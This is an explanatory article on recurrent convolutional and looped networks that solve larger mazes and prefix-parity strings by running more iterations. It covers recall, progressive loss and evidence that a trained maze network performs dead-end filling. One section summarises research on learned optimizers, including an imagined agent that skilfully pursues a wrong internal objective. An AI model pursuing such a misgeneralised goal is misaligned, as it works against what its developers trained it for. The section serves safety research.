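# Global problem solving by repeated local updates in recurrent networks

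## Local rules, repeated passes and the question of search

A weight-tied recurrent network is a neural network that repeatedly applies one small block of layers to its own output. Each application moves information only a short way, from a grid cell to the cells around it or from a graph node to its neighbours. But the answer can depend on the whole problem. In a maze, a wall in a far corner can determine which way to turn at the start. The weights do not fix how many times the block runs, so a user can run it more times after training, and some networks then solve problems far larger than any they were trained on. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) reports a network trained on mazes of 9 × 9 cells that solved 74% of a set of 201 × 201 mazes when the block ran for longer.

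Training may have taught the block a textbook algorithm, or something that resembles one on these mazes but fails on others. Even if the block has learned an algorithm for finding routes, it is still a question whether running it counts as searching for a route or only applies a fixed rule that reaches the same result.

### One block, many iterations

Most of these networks are convolutional. They represent the problem as a grid in which every cell holds a short list of numbers; for a maze image, three numbers give the colour of each pixel. A convolutional layer computes a new list for every cell from the old lists of that cell and its immediate neighbours, nine cells in all for a 3 × 3 filter. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and usually replaces negative results with zero. The weights are the same everywhere on the grid, so the layer applies one local update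 rule to every cell, setting its next state only from its own state and those of nearby cells. The rule does not depend on the size of the grid, so a network built entirely from such layers can run on mazes of different sizes.

An ordinary feed-forward network stacks a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) replaced the middle layers with a single four-layer block that is applied repeatedly, and each application is called an iteration. One of their networks has one layer before the block to encode the problem and three layers after it to turn the final state into an answer. With ten iterations, this network is 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers deep. Twenty iterations increase the depth to 84 layers without adding any weights.

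Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, write the general form in two lines, which come in slightly adapted notation to:

u(k) = T(u(k−1), d), for k = 1, …, K

answer = P(u(K))

Here d is the problem, u(k) is the state of the whole grid after k iterations, T is the repeated block and P is the readout that converts a state into an answer. A feed-forward network would need a different function at each step (T₁, T₂ and so on), so it could not continue past its last function. With a single T, the user can choose any number of iterations K.

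The network receives the problem d at every iteration, which Bansal and colleagues call recall. They added it because a network that receives the problem only once, as its starting state, can lose or distort it over thousands of iterations. Recall adds one layer per iteration, which brings their block to five layers.

### Reach

Repetition matters because each layer can move information only a limited distance. The receptive field of a cell is the region of the input that can influence it. For layers that do not skip cells, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as one plus the sum, over all layers, of the filter width minus one. Each layer with a three-wide filter therefore extends the field by one cell on either side.

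Suppose two corridors each have twelve cells in a row, all open except for a wall at cell 10 in corridor B. With a one-layer block, and leaving the encoder and readout aside, the state of cell 1 depends on cells 1 and 2 after one iteration and on cells 1 to 9 after eight. Those nine cells are identical in corridors A and B, so cell 1 has the same state in both, whatever the weights, and any answer computed from that state is also the same. The wall can first affect cell 1 at the ninth iteration. With a four-layer block, information can travel four cells per iteration, so the wall can affect cell 1 at the third.

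The distance information can travel in each iteration sets a minimum number of iterations, but meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee a solution. Bansal and colleagues report solving 201 × 201 mazes with 2,000 iterations, although a five-layer block can cross the 408 × 408 pixel images in 82. Some of the extra iterations may be unnecessary. But a rule that passes information only along open corridors has to follow every bend, and the route through a maze can be many times longer than the maze's side.

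A wide reach does not explain success on larger problems either. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to compute the running parity of 32-bit strings and tested them on longer strings. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings correctly. A 68-layer feed-forward network, which has the same reach as a recurrent network at 16 iterations, did far worse. Feed-forward networks of 132 to 528 layers fitted the training data well but never exceeded 53% on 40-bit strings.

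### A flood on a grid

Local rules that produce global results predate the networks that learn them. In 1957 E. F. Moore presented a method for finding the shortest path through a maze. As Estrin describes it in *Maze Structure and Information Retrieval*, the method tags the starting point with 0, every untagged point next to it with 1, every untagged point next to those with 2, and so on until the destination has a tag. It then traces a path back from the destination, moving each time to a neighbour with a smaller tag.

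In the grid below, # marks a wall. The start is at the top left and the goal is at the bottom right. Dots mark open cells that the flood had not reached when it arrived at the goal.

```
0   1   #   .
#   2   #   .
4   3   4   5
```

The goal gets the tag 5, which is the length of the shortest route. The walk back follows the tags 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and skips the dead end at the bottom left, which is also tagged 4. Each step involves only a point and its neighbours, yet the tags are true distances because the flood advances one step at a time in every open direction and so reaches each point by a shortest route.

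Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, hand-coded this flood as a neural network, without training. A neural cellular automaton is a single convolutional layer applied repeatedly to a grid. One number per cell records whether a flood from the start has arrived, another does the same for a flood from the goal, and a third counts the iterations since either flood arrived. An open cell floods as soon as a neighbour is flooded. Where the two floods meet, a path marker switches on and spreads outwards, each time to the neighbour that flooded exactly one iteration earlier, until it has traced the route to both ends. The network receives the original maze at every iteration, as in recall, so the path cannot run through walls.

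The construction proves that a repeated local layer can implement a shortest-path procedure, but not that training will find one. Earle and colleagues offer some empirical evidence in favour of weight tying. They trained automata on 16 × 16 mazes. In one comparison, their best weight-tied version had 22,464 weights and reached 89% accuracy on 32 × 32 mazes, while the best version with separate weights in each layer had 5.5 million weights and reached 82%. Both reached about 96% on mazes of the training size. At several other widths, the scores of both kinds varied by 40 percentage points or more between training runs, so the results favour weight tying but don't settle the question.

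### Solving larger instances and learning an algorithm

Logical extrapolation means solving instances that are larger or harder than any in training, usually by running more iterations. Knutson and colleagues use "learn an algorithm" to mean learning a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems. Performance on larger mazes directly tests only the scaling, so extrapolation alone does not show that a network has learned an algorithm in this sense.

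Larger test mazes, however, usually differ from the training mazes only in size. If the generator only produces tree mazes, in which exactly one route joins any two cells, then the large mazes are trees too. On a tree maze, the flood gives the same answer as dead-end filling, which deletes blind alleys until only the route remains. No number of tree mazes, whatever their size, could therefore distinguish the two methods by their answers. This is an example of an old point in the philosophy of psychology. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* observes that if one algorithm computes a given mapping from inputs to outputs, indefinitely many others do too.

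A network can match an algorithm at different levels. The weakest is producing the same outputs, and how much this tells us depends on the range of problems tested.

Agreement in errors is stronger evidence. A method used outside the conditions it works in tends to fail in a particular way, and there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For example, dead-end filling leaves every loop in a maze standing, because no cell on a loop is a dead end, whereas a flood with a walk back still returns a single shortest route. A network that gives the same wrong answer as a candidate algorithm in maze after maze is unlikely to do so by coincidence. Psychologists have long reasoned this way about people, and the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists both error evidence and intermediate-state evidence among the ways to test a theory of how a mind carries out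 a task.

Agreement in intermediate steps is the most demanding of the three levels. It is unusually easy to look for in weight-tied networks, because an investigator can apply the readout P after every iteration and compare the resulting pictures with the stages of the algorithm. But the pictures may omit much of what happens in the state. In Bansal and colleagues' maze network, the state holds 128 numbers per pixel and the readout reduces them to two. A stronger test is to alter the state partway through a run and check whether the network continues as the algorithm would from the altered state.

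Even that does not guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively through possible explanations. The researchers found several incompatible algorithms that passed the intervention test perfectly on the same network. The problem is somewhat smaller in a weight-tied network, where a single rule has to account for every iteration and every cell, which excludes many candidates. But "this network runs algorithm A" still means only that A predicts its outputs, errors and steps as far as anyone has checked.

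### Search, heuristics and learned optimizers

Once the algorithm is known, we can ask whether the network is searching. Search here means considering alternatives, scoring them by a criterion and selecting among them. A chess program that tries thirty moves, evaluates the position after each and plays the best one is searching. A heuristic, such as keeping one hand on the left wall of a maze or capturing an undefended queen, gives an answer without any such comparison. A person or a training process may have searched hard to find the heuristic, but following it takes no further search.

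The flood fits neither description well. It covers all open routes in parallel and finds the shortest. On the walk back, each step picks a neighbour by its tag, which looks like selection by a criterion. But no cell ever holds a complete route, so no cell can compare two routes. The same doubt applies to Bellman updates, the local revisions of value that planning methods use to compute best routes.

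The distinction matters to AI safety researchers because of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, is a trained model that fits this description. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, because its designer did the optimization. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and others define it differently.

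A learned optimizer can be good at pursuing the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. If its internal objective is to reach something red, then in a maze with blue doors and red objects it will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

They also offer a toy calculation of when training would favour search over heuristics. Let a task come in N varieties, each needing its own policy, and let training have a total effort P to spend. Building a search procedure that contributes x on every instance costs f(x), and the remaining effort, spread over all N varieties, goes into tuning fixed responses. Each instance then gets

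(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks but the second does not, so varied tasks favour search. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it favours heuristics learned during training.

Small iterated networks appealed to people studying learned optimizers because they combine several features that Hubinger and colleagues expected to encourage search: recurrence, shared weights, and tasks such as mazes, where a general route-finding method is shorter to specify than every turn of a long route. The networks are also small enough to examine, and the problems they solve have few standard algorithms, all well understood. Hubinger and colleagues had warned in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether any given model was a learned optimizer, and a maze solver with one reusable block is about the most favourable case for investigating that question.

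## Prefix sums: a sweep along a string that continues when run longer

The simplest problem on which researchers have tested these networks is one-dimensional. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit gives the parity of all the input bits up to that position: 1 if the number of ones so far is odd, 0 if it is even. For example:

```
input    1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0
output   1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0
```

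The third output is 0 because the first three inputs contain two ones. Changing any input flips the output at that position and every later one, so the last output depends on the whole string. If the string is random, a network that misses even one bit can do no better than chance on the last output. Prefix sums are therefore a cleaner test of long-distance communication than mazes, where many distant walls do not affect the route.

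### Sweeping and doubling

The obvious method is to go from left to right. If xᵢ is the input at position i and yᵢ the output, then

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ (modulo 2).

This update rule is local because each cell uses only its own input and its left neighbour's final answer. The answers become final one position at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the string's length.

Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer analysed a faster approach in *Parallel Prefix Computation* (1980). Addition modulo 2 is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms makes no difference to the total, so different positions can add up different stretches of the string at the same time and combine them later. In a simple version, every position first adds the value one place to its left, then the value two places to its left, then four:

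```
input                     1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0
add value 1 to the left   1 1 1 0 1 0 1 1
add value 2 to the left   1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1
add value 4 to the left   1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0
```

Positions with nothing that far to their left keep their current value. Each round doubles the number of bits a position has summed, so eight bits take three rounds and 512 bits take nine. But the ninth round combines values from positions 256 places apart. A filter three cells wide connects only neighboring cells, so a value would have to move across those 256 places one cell at a time, which cancels the time saved by doubling.

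Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, built the long connections into the architecture. Their network uses a small learned operator to merge adjacent pairs of symbols, then merges the results in pairs with the same operator until one vector remains. After training on strings of 1 to 40 symbols, it computed the parity of whole strings of 41 to 500 symbols with 100% accuracy, but did not compute the parity of every prefix. A classic recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, also scored 100%. Training can evidently find the right operator for either method when the architecture sets the order of operations. The convolutional networks have no such built-in order, because their filters cover left and right equally and every cell updates at every iteration, so their weights must learn to produce a sweep.

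### From 32 bits to 44

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 random 32-bit strings. They first compared recurrent and feed-forward networks of equal depth on 40-bit strings. With 9, 10 and 11 iterations, the recurrent networks solved 25%, 31% and 35% of the strings, while feed-forward networks of the same depths solved 22%, 25% and 23%. Sharing the weights alone therefore gave only a modest advantage, and the rise above 90% came from running the same weights for more iterations. The scores depend on the researchers' rule of taking each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident.

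They also plotted the network's confidence in each output bit after every iteration. In their example, a network trained to use ten iterations on 32-bit strings ran for eleven iterations on a 40-bit string. The early bits settled first, and the last bits settled only at the final iteration. The researchers likened this to a naive program that works through the string from start to end.

Part of that order was unavoidable. With four layers in the block and four outside it, after k iterations an output can depend only on inputs up to 4k + 4 cells away. The correct fortieth output depends on the first input, 39 cells away, so before the ninth iteration the network could get it right only by luck, whatever rule it had learned.

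A different local rule would finish the cells in the same order. Suppose every input bit travels right, one cell per step, and each cell adds the passing bits to a running total. The total in cell i is final when the first bit arrives, after i − 1 steps, just as in the sweep. The two rules differ only in what the cells hold before they finish, so the order in which they finish does not show which rule the network uses. Bansal and colleagues found that, after they flipped one input bit in a finished string, the network took longer to correct its answer the nearer the bit was to the start, but this does not distinguish the two rules either.

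Stronger evidence for a sweep comes from a different kind of network, the looped transformer, which is a weight-tied network whose block uses attention. Attention lets every position draw directly on any earlier one, so limited reach doesn't force the positions to finish in order. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers on the task of running a small machine that moves between states as it reads symbols, given a table of its moves. Prefix parity is the smallest interesting case, with the two states "even" and "odd". The machines in the experiment had four, six or eight states.

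The answer at position k first became correct at iteration k. Zhou and colleagues then took pairs of strings that differed early on but had the same later symbols. At iteration 8, they copied the 128 numbers held at position 8 from one string's run into the other's. The copy should have changed the later answers in 237 pairs. In all 237, and in each of ten separately trained networks, every answer from position 9 to position 32 followed the copied state. The later answers therefore depended on the state passed on from position 8, as they would in a sweep. The training schedule encouraged this, because the network was trained on strings of every length up to 32 with as many iterations as symbols, so the kth answer had to be ready by iteration k. For the convolutional networks, which were trained without such a schedule, a sweep is the simplest explanation of the observations, but the evidence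 is weaker.

### Overthinking and recall

More iterations can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. Networks of the 2021 design, widened and retrained with 30 iterations on 32-bit strings, peaked at 95% accuracy on 48-bit strings at iteration 42, and then their accuracy collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on 24-bit strings, which are shorter than those in training and which the networks had already solved. The networks solved no 512-bit strings.

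One cause is that a network without recall can lose the original string. In a sweep, cell 500 needs its own input bit when the front arrives, which may be hundreds of iterations after the start. Without recall, the state has to preserve that bit until then, although training only required it to last for 30 iterations. With recall, an extra layer merges the original string into the state at every iteration, so the bit is still available.

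Theory also supports recall. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves that without recall, the states in which a looped network can settle cannot depend strongly on the input, so the network has little means of reaching the answer to the particular problem it was given. An experiment on binary addition, where carries also travel along a string, provides further support. When Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed an extra injection of the input from their recurrent network in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, its accuracy at the training difficulty fell from 99% to 4%.

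Recall doesn't remove the other cause, which is that training usually scores the answer at one iteration and leaves later ones unconstrained. The transformers of Zhou and colleagues receive the input at every iteration. Yet when training scored only the last position, and only at the final iteration, accuracy on 32-symbol strings fell from 100% at iteration 32 to 61% at iteration 33 and 22% at iteration 64. Zhou and colleagues then changed only the scored position, choosing it at random in each string, so networks had to preserve answers they computed early until the final iteration. The new networks were still 99.8% correct at iteration 64.

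### Progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues dealt with the second cause by changing the training procedure. With a maximum of 30 iterations, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number n from 0 to 29, and a random number k from 1 to 30 − n.
2. Run the block n times without tracking gradients, the derivatives that determine how training changes each weight.
3. Run it k more times from the resulting state, now tracking gradients. Read out an answer and measure its error, L_progressive.
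4. Separately, run all 30 iterations from the beginning and measure the error of that answer, L_max.
5. Change the weights so as to reduce (1 − α) L_max + α L_progressive.

Suppose n is 12 and k is 5. Twelve iterations leave a partly finished answer, perhaps with mistakes, and training then changes the weights so that five more iterations improve it. Next time, n may be 3 or 20. A block that behaved differently at, say, its fifth iteration would do badly, so training favours a rule that makes progress from wherever it starts. α sets the weight of L_progressive in the loss. Bansal and colleagues set it to 1 for prefix sums, which leaves only L_progressive.

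They tested the two remedies separately and together. The table gives each version's highest average accuracy and the iteration at which it occurred.

| Network | 48-bit strings | Iteration | 512-bit strings | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, equal depth | 27.2% | – | 0% | – |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 94.6% | 42 | 0% | – |
| Progressive loss only | 97.7% | 27 | 11.3% | 171 |
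| Recall only | 99.97% | 46 | 96.2% | 466 |
| Recall and progressive loss | 99.96% | 26 | 97.1% | 237 |

On this task, recall accounts for nearly all the accuracy. Adding progressive loss raises accuracy on 512-bit strings by less than one percentage point, well within the variation between networks, but halves the number of iterations. Networks with both passed 97% accuracy after about 200 iterations.

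The random starting point improves accuracy somewhat. When Bansal and colleagues always set n to zero, so that every training run began from the fresh problem, average accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97.12% to 90.27%, with a wide spread between networks. They also tried penalising running time directly by weighting the loss more heavily at later iterations, but those networks solved only about 72% of the strings.

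Progressive loss varies the iteration at which training scores the answer and also cuts off the gradients from the first n iterations. Zhou and colleagues separated these two changes in their transformers. With random stopping points and gradients cut off, one of three networks learned to handle 32-symbol strings, and its accuracy had dropped to 27% by iteration 96. With the same stopping points but full gradients, all three learned the task and were still 98% correct at iteration 64. The random stopping point may therefore be the useful part, at least in that architecture. Zhou and colleagues adapted the method to a different network and task, so their result doesn't show that cutting gradients is unhelpful in the original setting.

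Overthinking remains a problem in current work. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that extra iterations let transformers of this type follow longer chains of reasoning steps than in training, but that too many made them worse. On prefix sums, Viakhirev and colleagues trained a generic recurrent network that reached 100% accuracy at its training difficulty after 16 iterations. With more iterations, its accuracy fell to 65% at that difficulty and from 56% to 4% at the next level. A version trained to come to rest kept its accuracy when run longer, but it solved only 23% at the training difficulty.

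### How fast the first bit can travel

For a 512-bit string, one can calculate the smallest number of iterations that could possibly be enough. Bansal and colleagues also use filters of length three, and recall brings the block to five layers, so after K iterations an output can depend on inputs up to 5K + 4 cells away. The last output needs the first input, which is 511 cells away:

5K + 4 ≥ 511, so K ≥ 101.4.

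The minimum is 102 iterations. At the 30 iterations used in training, the first bit can affect outputs only up to position 155, so the network cannot reliably compute later outputs without running longer.

The bound rules out two explanations of the networks' success. They cannot have learned to finish in nine rounds by doubling the distance each round, because their filters lack the long connections this requires. They also cannot be relying on a fixed window as short as the training strings, where no two bits were more than 31 cells apart. The state has to relay a summary of the earlier bits over sixteen times that distance. The bound doesn't determine what the summary is, or whether it is carried by a single front or many overlapping ones.

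The networks are slower than the bound. A front needs to advance only about one cell per iteration to finish 32 bits in 30 iterations. At that pace, 48 bits would take about 45 iterations and 512 bits about 495. The networks with recall alone peaked at 46 and 466. Training that scored only the thirtieth iteration seems to have produced a rule just fast enough to finish by then. Progressive loss often scores the answer earlier, which favours a faster front, and the networks trained with it covered about two cells per iteration. These speeds are rough because they come from the peaks of averaged curves, but they are consistent with a rule that moves steadily along the string and takes time proportional to its length.

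### Variation between training runs

The reported averages don't show how often training fails, because they leave out the failed networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found training on prefix sums unstable and kept only the networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training strings. Bansal and colleagues dropped networks below 99%, which removed 6 of the 20 trained with progressive loss but no recall, and none of the other prefix-sum networks.

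However, high training accuracy does not guarantee success on longer strings. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained the design with recall and progressive loss 30 times from random starting weights and tested each network on 10,000 strings of 512 bits. Only two of the 30 networks exceeded 90% accuracy.

They traced the problem to growth in the state. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector, and in these networks it was typically above one. Growth compounds, so a state that grew by 5% per iteration would be about four times its original size after 30 iterations, which a network could tolerate, but more than seven billion times after 466. The problem would not show up during training, which stops at 30 iterations.

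Bear and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights in the block so that no layer could magnify the difference between two states, a condition that also guarantees that the iteration converges. Of 30 networks trained this way, 28 exceeded 90%. The new design also had a different activation function, extra bias terms and batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Changing the activation function alone also improved the older design, so the constraint on growth may not explain all of the improvement.

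The figure of two in 30 applies to narrow networks, with 32 numbers per cell. Bansal and colleagues used 400. In the experiments of Bear and colleagues, wider networks were more likely to reach a low training loss, although the loss also spiked violently during training and some runs broke down. In *NeuralThink*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) reran the older design with its original code on the same task, training on 32 bits and testing on 512. Over ten runs it averaged 99.78% without progressive loss and 100% with it. The method can thus be very reliable on prefix sums when the network is wide enough, so the narrow version's low success rate isn't evidence against iteration itself.

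Looped transformers also vary a great deal between training runs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained them to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. Among networks that did equally well on short numbers, some kept working far beyond the training lengths, while others failed just past them. When the number of iterations in training equalled the number of digits, average accuracy on the long numbers had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between runs. For ordinary transformers it was below one point, but only because they all did badly.

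Kuo and colleagues propose that this happens because a fixed schedule ties the number of iterations to the length of the input, and a network can come to depend on that link. Randomly varying the number of iterations by up to five in either direction made the runs much more alike, and the answers changed less from one iteration to the next. Varying it by up to ten also reduced the spread but gave lower accuracy than five. More consistent runs aren't necessarily more correct, since random stopping can also stabilise a computation that doesn't extend to longer numbers.

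A network that works just beyond its training lengths may still fail on longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares a transformer that repeats one block as many times as the input has elements with a seven-layer transformer that used a similar amount of computation in training. On inputs of 11 to 19 elements, just beyond the training lengths, the repeated block gave fully correct answers 90.6% of the time and the seven-layer transformer 28.1%. On inputs of 20 to 40 elements, the repeated block's rate fell to 4.6%, even though it ran more iterations on longer inputs.

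## Mazes: dead-end filling recovered from a trained network

For prefix sums, the evidence favours a sweep along the string but cannot exclude other local rules that finish in the same order. The answer is more definite for mazes, where researchers have found a rule, simple enough to carry out by hand, that predicts what one trained network does, including its mistakes.

### The maze task

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the task. The input is a colour image of a maze with white corridors, black walls, a green start and a red goal. The network has to return a mask of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel on the route and a 0 everywhere else. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. The original collection had 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes, 9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13, with 10,000 of each size set aside for testing.

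According to *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023), the program starts with a square grid of points, each linked to the points beside it, and selects links by randomized depth-first search. The search moves from each point to a random unvisited neighbour. When there is none, it backs up to the last point that still has one, and it continues until it has visited every point. The links it has followed connect all the points without forming a loop, so every maze in the collection is a tree maze. The program draws the points and the chosen links as white cells and the unused links as black ones. A 9 × 9 maze has 25 points and 24 chosen links, so 49 of its 81 cells are open. Each cell takes up 2 × 2 pixels and the border is three pixels wide, so the image of an n × n maze is 2n + 6 pixels across.

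The correct masks come from breadth-first search, a flood of the kind Moore described. But any correct method gives the same masks on tree mazes, so training on them doesn't favour flooding over other methods. Swapping the start and the goal doesn't change the mask. Schwarzschild writes that the program places both at random, but Knutson and colleagues report that every start in the collection is at a dead end, which matters for where the networks fail.

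### From 9 × 9 to 801 × 801

In 2021, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 ones. A year later, Bansal and colleagues added recall and progressive loss and tested much larger mazes. They trained every version of the network on 9 × 9 mazes and ran the recurrent versions for at most 30 iterations during training. The table gives each version's highest average accuracy and the iteration at which it occurred.

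| Network | 13 × 13 mazes | Iteration | 59 × 59 mazes | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, equal depth | 38.2% | – | 0% | – |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 85.6% | 40 | 0% | – |
| Progressive loss only | 86.1% | 38 | 0% | – |
| Recall only | 99.9% | 94 | 82.7% | 999 |
| Recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 70 | 97.3% | 984 |

Without recall, no network solved any 59 × 59 maze. Progressive loss, which mostly saved time on prefix sums, also improved accuracy on mazes and cut the reported spread between networks from 15 percentage points to less than one. Its weight in the training loss was only 1%. Penalising running time directly again worked badly. Those networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones.

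The averages again leave out networks below 99% training accuracy, here one in five of those with recall. In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained the design with both remedies ten times and got an average of 91% on 59 × 59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine networks near 100% and one near 10% would give roughly those figures. When they redrew the mazes in smaller images, reduced from 24 pixels across to 11 for training and from 124 to 61 for testing, the average dropped to 43%. Their own recurrent network scored almost 100% on both kinds of image, so a local rule can solve the smaller mazes, but the older design learns to do so unreliably.

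The 74% accuracy that Bansal and colleagues report on 100 mazes of size 201 × 201 understates how well the network did. Of the 26 wrong answers, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. The whole test therefore had at most 62 wrong pixels, fewer than four in a million. Each cell of the maze covers four pixels, so the route is still easy to read when one pixel is wrong.

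Under all-or-nothing scoring, larger mazes also give a network more chances to fail. A 201 × 201 maze has 10.8 times as many pixels as a 59 × 59 maze. If mistakes occurred independently and at the same rate per pixel, a network that solved 97.3% of the smaller mazes would solve 0.973^10.8, or 74%, of the larger ones. This equals the measured score, though the exact match is partly luck, because the 97.3% is an average over several networks and a test on 100 mazes is uncertain by several points. Still, the drop from 97% to 74% is no reason to think the method itself gets worse as mazes grow.

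Knutson and colleagues retested the best published network, which they call DT-Net, on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. It solved all of them when run for 3,000 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues show a solved 801 × 801 maze but give no success rate for that size. They report 20,000 iterations in the text but 10,000 in the figure caption, which Schwarzschild's dissertation repeats. Both versions give the depth as 100,004 layers. The network has five layers per iteration and four outside the block, so 20,000 iterations make 100,004 layers and 10,000 make only 50,004. The correct number is therefore almost certainly 20,000.

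### Dead-end filling by hand

Dead-end filling works in rounds. Each round simultaneously fills every open cell that has at most one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. Filled cells count as walls in later rounds. The procedure stops when a round changes nothing.

In symbols, let xₖ(c) be 1 if cell c is open after k rounds and 0 if it is not, and let nₖ(c) be the number of open cells among its four neighbours. Then

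xₖ₊₁(c) = 1 exactly when xₖ(c) = 1 and either nₖ(c) ≥ 2 or c is the start or the goal.

This is a simple local update rule. Each cell needs to store only one number, and a single 3 × 3 filter can count its open neighbours.

Here is a small tree maze with start S and goal G. The copy on the right shows the round in which each cell fills.

```
S # . # . # G        S # 1 # 1 # G
. # . # . # .        . # 2 # 2 # .
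. # . . . # .        . # 5 4 3 # .
. # . # # # .        . # 6 # # # .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

In round 1, the two tips at the top fill, because each touches only one open cell. The start and the goal are also dead ends, but the rule never fills them. In round 2, the cells below the two tips fill. The shorter arm is then filled up to the junction in the middle row. The junction still has two open neighbours, so it stays open while the rest of the longer arm fills in rounds 3 and 4. The junction fills in round 5 and the cell below it in round 6. A seventh round changes nothing. The 15 cells that remain are the route, which goes down the left side, along the bottom and up the right side.

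### Why only the route survives

The rule never fills a cell on the route. Each route cell, apart from the start and the goal, has two neighbours on the route. While the whole route is open, each of these cells therefore has at least two open neighbours, and the rule does not fill it. The whole route is open at the start, so it stays open in every round.

Every cell off the route eventually fills. In a tree maze, each of these cells has exactly one neighbour nearer to the route, and any other neighbours are farther away. As long as some cells off the route are still open, those farthest from it have at most one open neighbour, because all their outward neighbours have already filled. They therefore fill in the next round, and the process continues until only the route is open.

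The same reasoning gives the number of rounds. The height of a cell off the route is the number of cells, including itself, in the longest corridor leading from it away from the route. Tips have height 1 and fill in round 1. A taller cell, of height h, has an outward neighbour of height h − 1 and none higher, while its inward neighbour is either higher than h or on the route. If every lower cell fills in the round equal to its height, this cell has at least two open neighbours until the end of round h − 1 and only one after that, so it fills in round h. The number of rounds is therefore the greatest height in the maze, which is the depth of its deepest side branch.

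The number of rounds doesn't depend on the length of the route. If the bottom corridor in the example were a hundred cells longer, dead-end filling would still finish in six rounds, but a flood from the start would need a hundred more steps to reach the goal. Filling takes longer than flooding when the route is short and the maze has one very long blind alley.

The rule can also finish well within the 30 iterations used in training. The five-layer block can carry information at most five pixels, or two and a half cells, per iteration, so 30 iterations allow up to 75 rounds. No side branch in a 9 × 9 maze is deeper than 46 cells, because only 49 cells are open and even the shortest route uses three.

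### What other methods would look like

Although their finished masks are identical on tree mazes, flooding, wall following and dead-end filling produce different pictures along the way.

In the example, a flood from the start spreads into every corridor, including dead ends, and takes 14 steps to reach the goal. The mask stays empty until then and afterwards grows back from the goal one cell at a time. If floods start from both ends, as in the automaton that Earle and colleagues coded by hand, they meet after about seven steps and the mask grows outwards from the middle of the route.

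A wall follower would appear as a single moving point while the rest of the picture stayed still. It would need 30 steps with its left hand on the wall, since it would explore the whole side branch, but only 14 with its right hand, since it would skip the branch.

Dead-end filling starts at every dead end at once, including any far from the start and the goal. It fills each corridor from the closed end inwards, and the corridors left unfilled form the route.

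A network may produce a sequence of pictures that matches a classical method and still not generalise as the method does. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* describes recurrent convolutional networks trained to follow, step by step, search strategies inspired by classical algorithms. The networks reproduced the strategies on test mazes, but in every test they generalised worse than networks trained only on the final answers, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections.

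### Negative and positive paint

Nobody taught DT-Net any intermediate steps, but its readout can show them. The readout gives each pixel one score for being on the route and another for being off it. Subtracting the second from the first after each iteration produces a picture with positive and negative regions. In one such sequence, a network of this design, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, runs for 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. The pictures suggest the following procedure:

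1. Find the dead ends, meaning white cells with walls on three sides, and paint them negative. Paint the start and the goal positive.
2. At each iteration, spread both kinds of paint along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until paint has arrived along every corridor but one.
4. If all the paint that has arrived is negative, paint the junction negative. If any of it is positive, paint the junction positive. Then continue into the remaining corridor.

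In a tree maze the waiting always ends, for much the same reason that dead-end filling never gets stuck. As long as unpainted cells remain, at least one of them has no more than one unpainted neighbour.

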